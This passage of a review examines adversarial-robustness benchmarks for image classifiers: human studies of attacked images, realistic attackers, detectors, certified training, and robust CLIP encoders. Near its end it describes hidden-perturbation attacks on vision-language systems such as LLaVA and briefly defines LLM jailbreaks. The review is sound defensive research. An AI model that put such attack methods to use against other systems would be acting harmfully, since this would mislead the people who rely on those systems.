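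| Veerabadran and colleagues | about 390 people per main experiment | no limit | 2/255 to 16/255 | small bias towards the attacker's class |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 people | 200 ms | Euclidean length up to 30 | about 90% of answers no longer match the original class |
| Guo and colleagues | 21 recording sites | 100 ms | Euclidean length 1 to 10 | neurons slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks |

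Elsayed and colleagues briefly showed people images and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more errors on attacked images than on images with the same perturbation added upside down, so lower image quality alone didn't cause the errors. When neither option was correct, people chose the attacker's class more often than chance. Given unlimited time, they generally still saw the original class, so the researchers conclude that the attack fooled hurried viewers without changing what the image showed.

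Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same image side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, with changes of 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version altered to look more like the named class 52% of the time. A neural network that the attack hadn't targeted chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but tiny, and they made few errors when naming single images, even with changes of 16 levels, twice the CIFAR budget of 8/255. That budget alone therefore can't explain why Bartoldson and colleagues' raters made so many errors.

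The main reason is probably that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a robust network. Gaziv and colleagues compared ordinary and robust networks using the same images, nine animal classes and the same budgets. Images designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people. When the images were designed to fool a robust network, about 90% of people's answers at the largest budget no longer matched the original class.

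When the attacker aimed for a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine classes. The perturbations had evidently added visible features of the new class. The error rate alone could not rule out that people no longer recognised anything, because random guessing would also be wrong 89% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption.

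However, Gaziv and colleagues' largest budget, a Euclidean length of 30, is enough to change every value in their 224 × 224 images by about 20 levels, five times the usual ImageNet budget. They found weaker targeted effects with networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the kind used on the main leaderboards. CIFAR images are also much smaller, which may make them easier to turn into something else. Showing the same raters CIFAR images attacked through an ordinary network would help separate the effect of image size from that of the robust network.

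The neurons Guo and colleagues tested were about a tenth as sensitive to attack as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The neurons may be more sensitive than measured, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them. A change of length 2.5 to an image from a neuron's least preferred class could make the neuron respond about as strongly as it does to an image from its most preferred class.

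Perception may be robust even when individual neurons are not, because the brain may combine many neurons in a way that corrects their errors. Guo and colleagues leave open whether this happens or whether primate vision is less robust than people assume. Later results from Gaziv and colleagues support the second explanation, at least for larger perturbations.

Experiments like these can also overstate how far people and networks agree. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often predict how a network will label an image designed to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and answer options. People may pick the option that fits a superficial feature such as colour. Bartoldson and colleagues'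 raters also had to choose from a fixed list, and an image could count as deceptive even if the raters had low confidence, so some of these images may be better described as ambiguous.

### Changing the class without changing the answer

Benchmarks assume that a perturbation within the budget never changes the correct label. When a perturbation makes a horse look like a dog, the benchmark still marks "horse" as correct and "dog" as wrong, even though "dog" is the more reasonable answer.

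Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied these undeserved successes, which they call invariance adversarial examples. They define the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true class as:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here y is the original label of image x, Δ is the perturbation and O is the label people would give. ⊥ stands for an image that people can't assign to any class. If training makes a network keep its answer for every perturbation within a budget larger than ε*, the network must mislabel some images whose class has changed. With a smaller budget, it may still fail on larger changes that people would ignore.

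A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes could avoid this conflict. But finding one is as hard as solving the classification problem, because anyone who had it could label every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known image.

Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 handwritten test digits from MNIST. For each one, they found a similar training digit from another class, shifted or rotated it slightly to improve the match, and used it to change the original. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of its full range, 37% of the altered digits looked like a different digit to people. When the researchers made the changes by hand, 88% did.

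They then tested a network that was mathematically proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly under any change within that budget. Its labels matched people's on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when people now saw a different digit.

The MNIST budget is nearly 13 times the CIFAR one, so these rates don't carry over to CIFAR. Tramèr and colleagues argued that the same trade-off affects natural images but was not yet visible because networks for them weren't robust enough. The invalid CIFAR images suggest it may be becoming visible. To find out how often the record network keeps its answer when it shouldn't, researchers would have to search for perturbations that change people's answers but not the network's, which is the opposite of what AutoAttack searches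 for.

The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a mixture of a horse and a dog after a ten-step training attack, but is still labeled "horse" for training. They don't report how often this happens. If it happens often, adversarial training partly teaches networks to ignore differences that people consider real.

### Well-separated classes and invalid images

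Yang and colleagues' distance measurements seem to rule out invalid images, because an attack within the budget can't turn a picture of a horse into any dog picture in the dataset, or even come close.

An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by up to 8 levels can alter edges and textures throughout it. An attacked image of a horse can therefore look like a dog without matching any particular photograph of one.

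Both findings can be true, because the perfectly robust classifier that Yang and colleagues describe would have to label some dog-like images as horses. Invalid images limit the score of a classifier that agrees with people, but not necessarily the score of every classifier. Proving a limit for every classifier would require an attacked horse image that could also be a real photograph of a dog.

### What "human-level robustness" can mean

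One standard for human-level robustness is to match the 90.46% that people scored in Bartoldson and colleagues' study on images designed to fool the record network. This standard is demanding for that network, because the images that separate it from people are the ones it misclassified. It would be less demanding for another network, which the attack would probably fool less often.

Another standard is whether networks resist attacks aimed directly at them as well as people resist attacks aimed directly at people. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain, so there is no human score to compare with 73.71%. Gaziv and colleagues came closest to this comparison by showing the same attacked images to people and to a second copy of the robust network, trained from a different random start. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the network. This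 suggests that people are still more robust, but an attack designed with better knowledge of human vision might narrow the gap.

A network could also count as human-level if it gives attacked images the same labels as people do. For the record network, this standard would count the 284 deceptive images as correct and exclude the other 443 invalid ones. If people still see the original class in the 7,371 images that the network gets right, its score would be 7,655 out of 9,557, or about 80%. This standard fits the purpose of an image classifier best, because when an attack changes the class people see, it gives credit for the new label and not the original one. Applying it would take a lot of work, since an attack produces different images for each network and people would have to label each new set.

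## Whether the benchmarks measure security

Papers on adversarial training often present it as a defense against attackers, such as someone trying to trick a self-driving car or a content filter. Robust accuracy measures security only if real attackers resemble the benchmark's attacker, who knows the whole network, is given a randomly chosen image and can change each pixel value by only a few levels.

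### Attackers with more freedom

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) classifies attackers by the inputs they are free to submit.

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given picture so slightly that nobody could tell | none found |
| Keep the content of a given picture or video | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
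| Submit something that looks genuine | wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Deliver some content or function, in any form | sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service whose attackers need their changes to be invisible and found none. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the worse picture. Subtle changes may help an attacker go unnoticed for longer, but if they fail, the attacker can switch to obvious ones.

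The usual examples of attacks don't fit the benchmark either. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera tickets would do better to coat the licence plate with a spray that overexposes photographs, because the people who review the photographs can't read the plate either.

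An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to change it. The attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The record robust network on CIFAR-10 mislabels 6.32% of them, while the best ordinary classifier mislabels 0.5%. An attacker would need about 16 tries on average against the robust network and 200 against the ordinary one.

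Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the limit on pixel changes it was trained to withstand. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, so the digits stayed legible. The network misclassified all of them. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It succeeded within six tries half the time.

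### Attacks on deployed systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and then studied three cases.

A security company's phishing detector uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades. This sample can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, because it excludes phishing pages that the detector confidently misclassified as legitimate.

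Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated probing, partly with methods that use no machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The detector combines evidence from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may never learn which of their changes made a difference. Without that feedback, even a gradient-free attack has little information to guide it.

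In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, contestants had to alter the code of phishing pages without changing their appearance (CUJO AI, *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, 2021). The winning team needed 320 queries to the detector but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. They conclude that the number of queries, which researchers usually report, is a poor measure of an attack's cost because it leaves out people's time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

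These cases are good evidence that simple attacks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. None of the three involves photographs, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection systems, but cites the same work and adds no new search.

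Attackers can also find adversarial examples without gradients. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how attacks on one learned component of Gmail's malware detection could bypass the whole system. They also considered an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, much as Square Attack does with images. These were researchers' tests, so they show what is possible but are not evidence of what criminals do.

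### Are the benchmark's attacks too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because a simple program can detect its changes. Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of regular waves, and learns which wave patterns attacks leave behind. They attacked an ordinary WRN-28-10 and measured how often each attack both changed the predicted label and escaped detection. The ranges below cover four versions of the detector on CIFAR-10.

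| Attack | Changed the label | Changed the label and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0–7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 46–55% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 41–54% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, while the PGD attacks in AutoAttack can use the whole perturbation budget. The detector missed about half of the smaller changes, which is little better than chance. It caught AutoAttack more easily on larger images. A version that uses only the image missed 11% of attacks on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and 4% at 64 × 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images may not carry over to practical uses.

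If they are right, robust accuracy understates the security of a network that has a detector in front of it. But they don't describe any attack designed to both evade the detector and fool the network. Gilmer and colleagues point out that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many detectors with such attacks. Detectors also raise false alarms. One version caught every AutoAttack picture on CIFAR-10, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 8% of unaltered pictures, if the test used equal numbers of each. The record network mislabels a smaller share of unaltered pictures than that.

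*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, raises the more practical objection that AutoAttack hardly differentiates between networks without adversarial training. It pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, so the study used weaker attacks for its main results. AutoAttack is useful for comparing robust networks, but it gives little information about the ordinary networks most people use.

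### The case for a small, fixed test

Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism, calling robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". A network that scores low when each value may change by 8 levels is also insecure against any attacker who can make those changes and others. A high score doesn't establish security against such attackers.

A network that fails the benchmark is also insecure against an attacker who can make larger changes, but only if that attacker can find the small change that fools it. A spammer who gets no feedback from the network can alter an image more than the benchmark allows, but has much less information about which alterations will work. A network could therefore fail the benchmark and still be safe from that spammer.

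A precise task also makes results comparable. An earlier website, RobustML, listed each team's claims beside outside evaluations, but too few people submitted them. RobustBench runs the same attacks on every network, which exposed many unreliable claims. A test built around realistic attackers would be harder to standardise, because a spammer and an illegal streamer have different aims and means.

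Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it. He argues that research on small changes can reveal basic weaknesses of neural networks, whether or not anyone exploits them. For security, he also thinks the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them on other networks. Small gradient-based changes produce errors of this kind on most undefended networks.

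The paper also describes how researchers first studied small-change attacks as a toy problem. They chose it because it was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would generalise. By 2018 the solutions did not seem to generalise, though measurements since then are more mixed.

### Larger budgets and unfamiliar changes

The ImageNet results are mixed on this question. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B lost nearly half of its robust accuracy when the L-infinity budget doubled, but AdvXL also resisted attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change to the image or the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

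*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks that look quite different, including warping the picture, altering its JPEG encoding, and covering it with artificial fog, snow or striped noise. An optimiser adjusts each effect to mislead the network, for example by choosing the brightness of each snowflake.

The networks are ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes with increasing L-infinity budgets. Each robustness score is a network's accuracy, totalled over six strengths of an attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six kinds of attack that the networks did not train on.

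| Training budget, in levels out of 255 | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Euclidean score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Training with a budget of 4 levels, the usual one on ImageNet, tripled the score on unforeseen attacks. Beyond 8 levels, the L-infinity score stayed high while the other scores fell, which suggests that the network was specialising in the attack it trained on. Training against Euclidean attacks scored higher on unforeseen attacks, at 50.7. Training against both kinds at once took twice the computation and scored only 50.9.

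This experiment varied the training budget, whereas the leaderboard measures accuracy at a fixed budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the record networks have specialised too far. AdvXL's resistance to attacks it had not trained on suggests that at least some progress on the benchmark is general.

### Do leaderboard scores predict broader robustness?

A 2023 revision of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, tests well-known networks on the full ImageNet task. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, averages accuracy under eight attacks: warping, snow, striped noise, JPEG changes, pixelation, wood-grain patterns, a colour "glitch" and coloured polygons laid over the picture (Kaleidoscope). The table shows this average and the accuracy under four of the attacks. The L-infinity column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

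| Network | Clean | L-infinity | Average of eight | JPEG | Snow | Warping | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
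| ConvNeXt-B, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| ViT-B, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 42.6% | 46.2% |

Among ResNet-50s, adversarial training improves accuracy against unfamiliar changes, though accuracy remains very low. The robust ConvNeXt-B does better than an ordinary Swin-B of similar size on four of the eight attacks. It is much better against JPEG changes and snow, but worse against warping, striped noise, glitches and polygons.

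Among the adversarially trained networks, large differences in L-infinity accuracy correspond to differences in broader robustness. The ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B are well ahead of both ResNet-50s on each measure, although their higher clean accuracy probably accounts for some of this. Small differences, such as the gaps of about a point that determine many leaderboard places, do not predict broader robustness in this comparison. The ConvNeXt-B beats the ViT-B by 0.9 points on the L-infinity test but trails it by 3.5 points on the average of the eight attacks.

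DINOv2 has the highest average, although it was not adversarially trained. It is also larger than the other networks and was trained on many more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The result does show that high L-infinity accuracy isn't necessary for doing comparatively well on this benchmark. Croce and colleagues' claim that robustness to small changes is necessary holds only for attackers who can make those changes.

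ImageNet-UA doesn't show what real attackers do, since its attacker also has the whole network and computes gradients. Without an optimiser, the same effects do only moderate damage, similar to common corruptions such as noise or bad weather. RobustBench ranks networks on common corruptions in a separate list, by average rather than worst-case accuracy. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested changes made without gradients. Adversarial training of ResNet-50s helped with changes to the structure of pictures but not to their colours.

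### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Small hidden changes are a more plausible threat to systems in which a language model answers questions about pictures. *Robust CLIP* (2024) notes that two such systems, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP's picture encoder unchanged. Anyone can download that encoder and compute its gradients, so attackers have white-box access to an important part of the system. An attacker who posts a picture for others to ask about also has a reason to hide the changes, because those people can see the picture. Apruzzese and colleagues collected their evidence in 2022, before LLaVA existed, and it is of little use for judging this risk.

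A robust encoder can replace the original one. An early method, TeCoA, trains CLIP's encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. The encoder tends to overfit to those classes, which is a problem for a system that must describe anything. *Robust CLIP* proposes FARE, which needs neither labels nor text:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big)$$

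Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one, and each turns a picture into a list of numbers. The attacker looks for the change δ that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output on the unaltered picture, and training reduces that distance. The new encoder therefore stays close to the original on ordinary pictures, so the language model can still use its output. In an example from the paper, LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 still gave a good answer under attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* addresses TeCoA's overfitting differently, by training with detailed captions instead of class names.

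In the captioning test in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adversarially trained encoders partly protected LLaVA. Under the most damaging attack, it kept 42% of its score with the larger AdvXL encoder and 15% with a smaller ViT-B. AdvXL was also the better ImageNet classifier, so leaderboard progress carried over to a task the leaderboard doesn't test. Adversarial training alone doesn't explain the gap, because the two encoders differ in size and training data.

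Robustness on ImageNet carried over only partly to captioning. AdvXL's largest network keeps about 85% of its clean accuracy when an attacker tries to change its ImageNet label, while LLaVA kept about half that share of its captioning score under attack. The comparison is rough because the scores and attacks differ, and a caption contains many more details that an attacker can change than a single label does. A robust accuracy of 71% does not mean that a system's answer has a 71% chance of surviving an attack.

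### How common must attacks be?

Goodfellow suggests choosing a network by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose attackers supply a share p of the pictures and every error is equally bad. An adversarially trained network makes fewer errors than an ordinary one when

$$p>\frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}+\Delta_{\text{attacked}}}$$

where the first Δ is the clean accuracy it gives up and the other is the accuracy it gains under attack. The table applies this to networks discussed above. It takes the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy as 99.5% and its accuracy under attack as zero.

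| Robust network | Ordinary network | Attack | Share of attacked pictures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | best CIFAR-10 classifier | L-infinity, 8/255 | 22% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | best CIFAR-10 classifier | L-infinity, 8/255 | 7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | Swin-B | L-infinity, 4/255 | 14% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | Swin-B | average of eight unforeseen attacks | 56% |

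A robust model is the better choice only if attackers supply a large enough share of the pictures it classifies. For the attack that the leaderboard tests, progress since 2017 has cut that share by two thirds, partly because clean accuracy also improved. For unforeseen attacks, attackers would have to supply more than half of all pictures before the robust ConvNeXt-B became the better choice.

Even 56% is too low if an attacker can pick the most effective of the eight attacks. Polygons reduce the ConvNeXt-B to 2.5% accuracy, and JPEG changes reduce the Swin-B to zero. That leaves so little to gain that attackers would have to supply at least 79% of the pictures. A few points on the leaderboard can therefore matter when attackers must keep their changes small, but hardly matter when they can change the pictures however they like.

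## What the slow progress implies for the defence

Adversarially trained classifiers lose some accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel measured this loss by comparing 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the average loss in percentage points.

| Test | Against a matched architecture | Direct matches only | Against the best ordinary classifier | Ten most robust networks against the best ordinary classifier |
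|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

Matching the architecture helps separate the accuracy lost to adversarial training from the accuracy lost to an older network design. But many robust networks use architectures that have no published score for ordinary training. Bunzel found direct matches for 90 networks and used a related architecture as a proxy for another 94. The proxy for a WRN-70-16, for example, is the much smaller WRN-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

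The proxy matching on CIFAR-100 appears to contain an error. Bunzel puts a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points behind its match, which implies that the match scores 95.34%. That is the WRN-40-8's score on CIFAR-10. The largest gap on the CIFAR-100 list, 34.48 points, is also the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% of Gowal and colleagues' network. An ordinary WRN-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would put the first network's gap at 5.6 points. The mean of 17.5 is therefore too high. The direct-match figure of 14.0 avoids the problem but covers only ten networks.

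Two other flaws matter less. Some figure captions conflict with the tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 network below 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.5%. Bunzel also ranks MeanSparse networks first by their uncorrected AutoAttack scores, but this hardly affects the gaps in clean accuracy.

The averages include many old networks, so they overstate what a user would lose today. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 network's clean accuracy is 12.4 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and the 2024 record network's is 5.8 points below. On ImageNet, the largest AdvXL network has 83.9% clean accuracy, which is 7.1 points below the best ordinary classifier but above the ordinary median of 82.6%. This network is not among Bunzel's 30, none of which reaches that median.

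### One picture in four

The record CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% robust accuracy. If a website used it to sort uploaded pictures and an attacker had a copy, the attacker could make it misclassify 26.29% of randomly chosen pictures, or about one in four.

An attacker who can choose among several pictures is much more likely to succeed. The chance that at least one of k random pictures works is 1 − 0.7371^k, which is 78% for five pictures and 95% for ten. The attacker can test them all privately and upload only one that works, so limiting the number of uploads wouldn't help.

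The attacker now has to try 3.8 pictures on average to find one that works, compared with 1.8 against the 2017 network. For this attacker, seven years of progress therefore mean two more tries. The average would be 10 at 90% robust accuracy and 100 at 99%.

The record network offers more protection when the attacker needs one particular picture to be misclassified. The network gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, so retrying helps only if the attacker finds a better perturbation. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label will also succeed less often. Both cases still assume that the attacker has the network and needs to keep the changes small.

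### Proof at the same budget

The 73.71% is only an upper bound, whereas certified accuracy counts only pictures proved safe within the budget. Most certified training methods at 8/255 rely on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker can reach, such as 112 to 128, then calculates the resulting range for every value in each layer, up to the output scores. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, no attack within the budget can succeed.

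Interval bound propagation (IBP) usually calculates ranges that are too wide because it treats values as independent even when they are related. If two neurons copy the same pixel, whose range is 16 wide, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP gives a range of −16 to +16. The excess grows from layer to layer, so a network needs special training to keep the ranges narrow, and this training lowers its accuracy.

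Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, try to recover some of that accuracy with help from an adversarially trained network. They call this network the teacher and train a student with the same seven-layer design to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Here P_t(x) is the teacher's class probabilities for the original image, and P_s(x + δ) is the student's for the attacked image. The left-hand term penalises differences between them. L_IBP is the loss calculated from the worst-case scores within the IBP bounds, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

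The table compares the results at 8/255 with those of plain IBP and SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz architecture. The IBP figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record network, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | no figure |
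| Teacher, Melis and colleagues | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Plain IBP | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | no figure | 40.39% |

Nearly all of the student's measured robustness has been proved, but almost none of the teacher's has. The teacher's figure of about 0% is rough, because it comes from only the first ten pictures, none of which the verification program proved robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds. If the program could prove a quarter of all pictures robust, it would still fail on ten in a row about one time in 18. Running out of time also doesn't show that a picture is vulnerable.

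Exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with network size, and the record network has 366 million weights, so researchers are unlikely to prove much of its 73.71% robust accuracy soon. A user who needs a guarantee at 8/255 has to use a different network, with at best about 40% certified accuracy and clean accuracy 39 points lower.

Certified accuracy is much higher at smaller budgets. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues reach 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy. Other methods certify robustness to changes up to a given Euclidean length, which guarantees robustness only to small L-infinity changes. Changing all 3,072 values by the same amount gives a Euclidean length about 55 times that amount, so a guarantee for a length of 108/255 covers L-infinity changes of just under 2/255. One such network in the 2025 paper has 42.5% certified accuracy at that length but only 21.0%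 accuracy under attack at 8/255. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, also gives small L-infinity guarantees, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes to theoretical limits.

### Better algorithms or more scale

Debenedetti and colleagues oppose relying on more compute to improve robustness, partly because of its environmental cost. In their experiments, electricity use grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.95, so ten times the compute would use about nine times the electricity. Under their power law for robust accuracy, it would multiply that accuracy by only 1.02. Bartoldson and colleagues also conclude that meaningful progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

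There is good evidence that compute alone brings small gains, at least near the scales Debenedetti and colleagues tested. But that doesn't mean better algorithms will bring large ones. Since late 2020, methods that use no extra images have gained at most about three points on CIFAR-10. The case for algorithms is stronger if image generators count as algorithms, because a newer generator seems to explain much of the progress between 2021 and 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend more work on generating and using extra data.

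Bartoldson and colleagues' additive scaling law predicts a gain of about two points from ten times the record network's compute. A much larger gain from the same recipe would count against their position, as would several more years of new methods failing to beat the best existing recipe with the same data and compute.

Wang, Li and colleagues, who built AdvXL, argue for scaling data and models together. The main evidence is their 71.0% on ImageNet. Their argument conflicts less with the CIFAR-10 forecasts than it seems to, because they too saw little benefit from enlarging only the network, and they could add more than a billion real images, which CIFAR-10 researchers can't do. Zimmerli and colleagues put more weight on data quality, architecture and training objectives than on raw scale.

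Generated images may be able to replace web images in adversarial training. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, the highest claimed score. Its lead over AdvXL is about half a point, which is less than the sampling error if the team used the standard 5,000 images. The team also had to change the training to limit oscillations in the loss and overfitting, so scaling needed better methods as well as more resources.

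*Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends adversarial training beyond classifiers, using adversarial images both to train CLIP and to train LLaVA to follow instructions. Large vision-language systems can therefore include adversarial training at more than one stage, but this result doesn't show how far ImageNet accuracy can rise.

The argument for scale would be much weaker if an independent test lowered AdvXL's score from 71.0% to near 60%, or if another tenfold increase in both pictures and weights added less than one percentage point. Even if the 71.0% holds, an attacker who can choose which picture to alter needs to try an average of only 3.4 pictures to fool the model, and that is with ImageNet's smaller perturbation budget.

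### A different benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues also want to change the test by removing the invalid images, which raises their own network's score to 79.49%.

The proposal would rank networks unfairly, because the 727 images it would remove come from attacks on the proposers' own network, which got all of them wrong. If another network also scored 73.71% but failed on different images, it might get 73.71% of those 727 right. Removing them would then leave its score unchanged but raise the first network's by almost six points, even though the two are equally robust. A fair version would need a separate list for each network.

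They also suggest designing attacks that produce only valid images. Nothing would then need to be removed, but the attack would need a reliable test for when a picture stops showing its class. Tramèr and colleagues' argument about distance measures suggests that this test could be as hard as classifying the pictures.

The right change also depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists reasons to study defences, including protecting against real attackers and measuring the gap between machines and people. Removing invalid images makes the comparison with people fairer. Invalid images matter less in a security test, which needs attackers with more freedom and more realistic goals.

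The case for removing images would weaken if a larger human study found that people who didn't know about the attack still recognised the original class in nearly all of them. The present scores would then need little correction. A broader security test would add little if it ranked networks in the same order as AutoAttack, though the ImageNet comparisons suggest that the order would differ when scores are close.

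### Problems that are harder to define

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They call robustness to small changes to an input a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. Researchers now study attacks on large language models (LLMs), a problem that Rando and colleagues consider harder to define, solve and evaluate.

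A jailbreak is a text that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. For image attacks, it makes sense to limit how much the attacker may change the image, because the right answer depends on what it shows. Replacing a cat with a dog would change the right answer, so it would not be an interesting attack. But a language model should never produce certain content, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. "Harmful" also has no formal definition.

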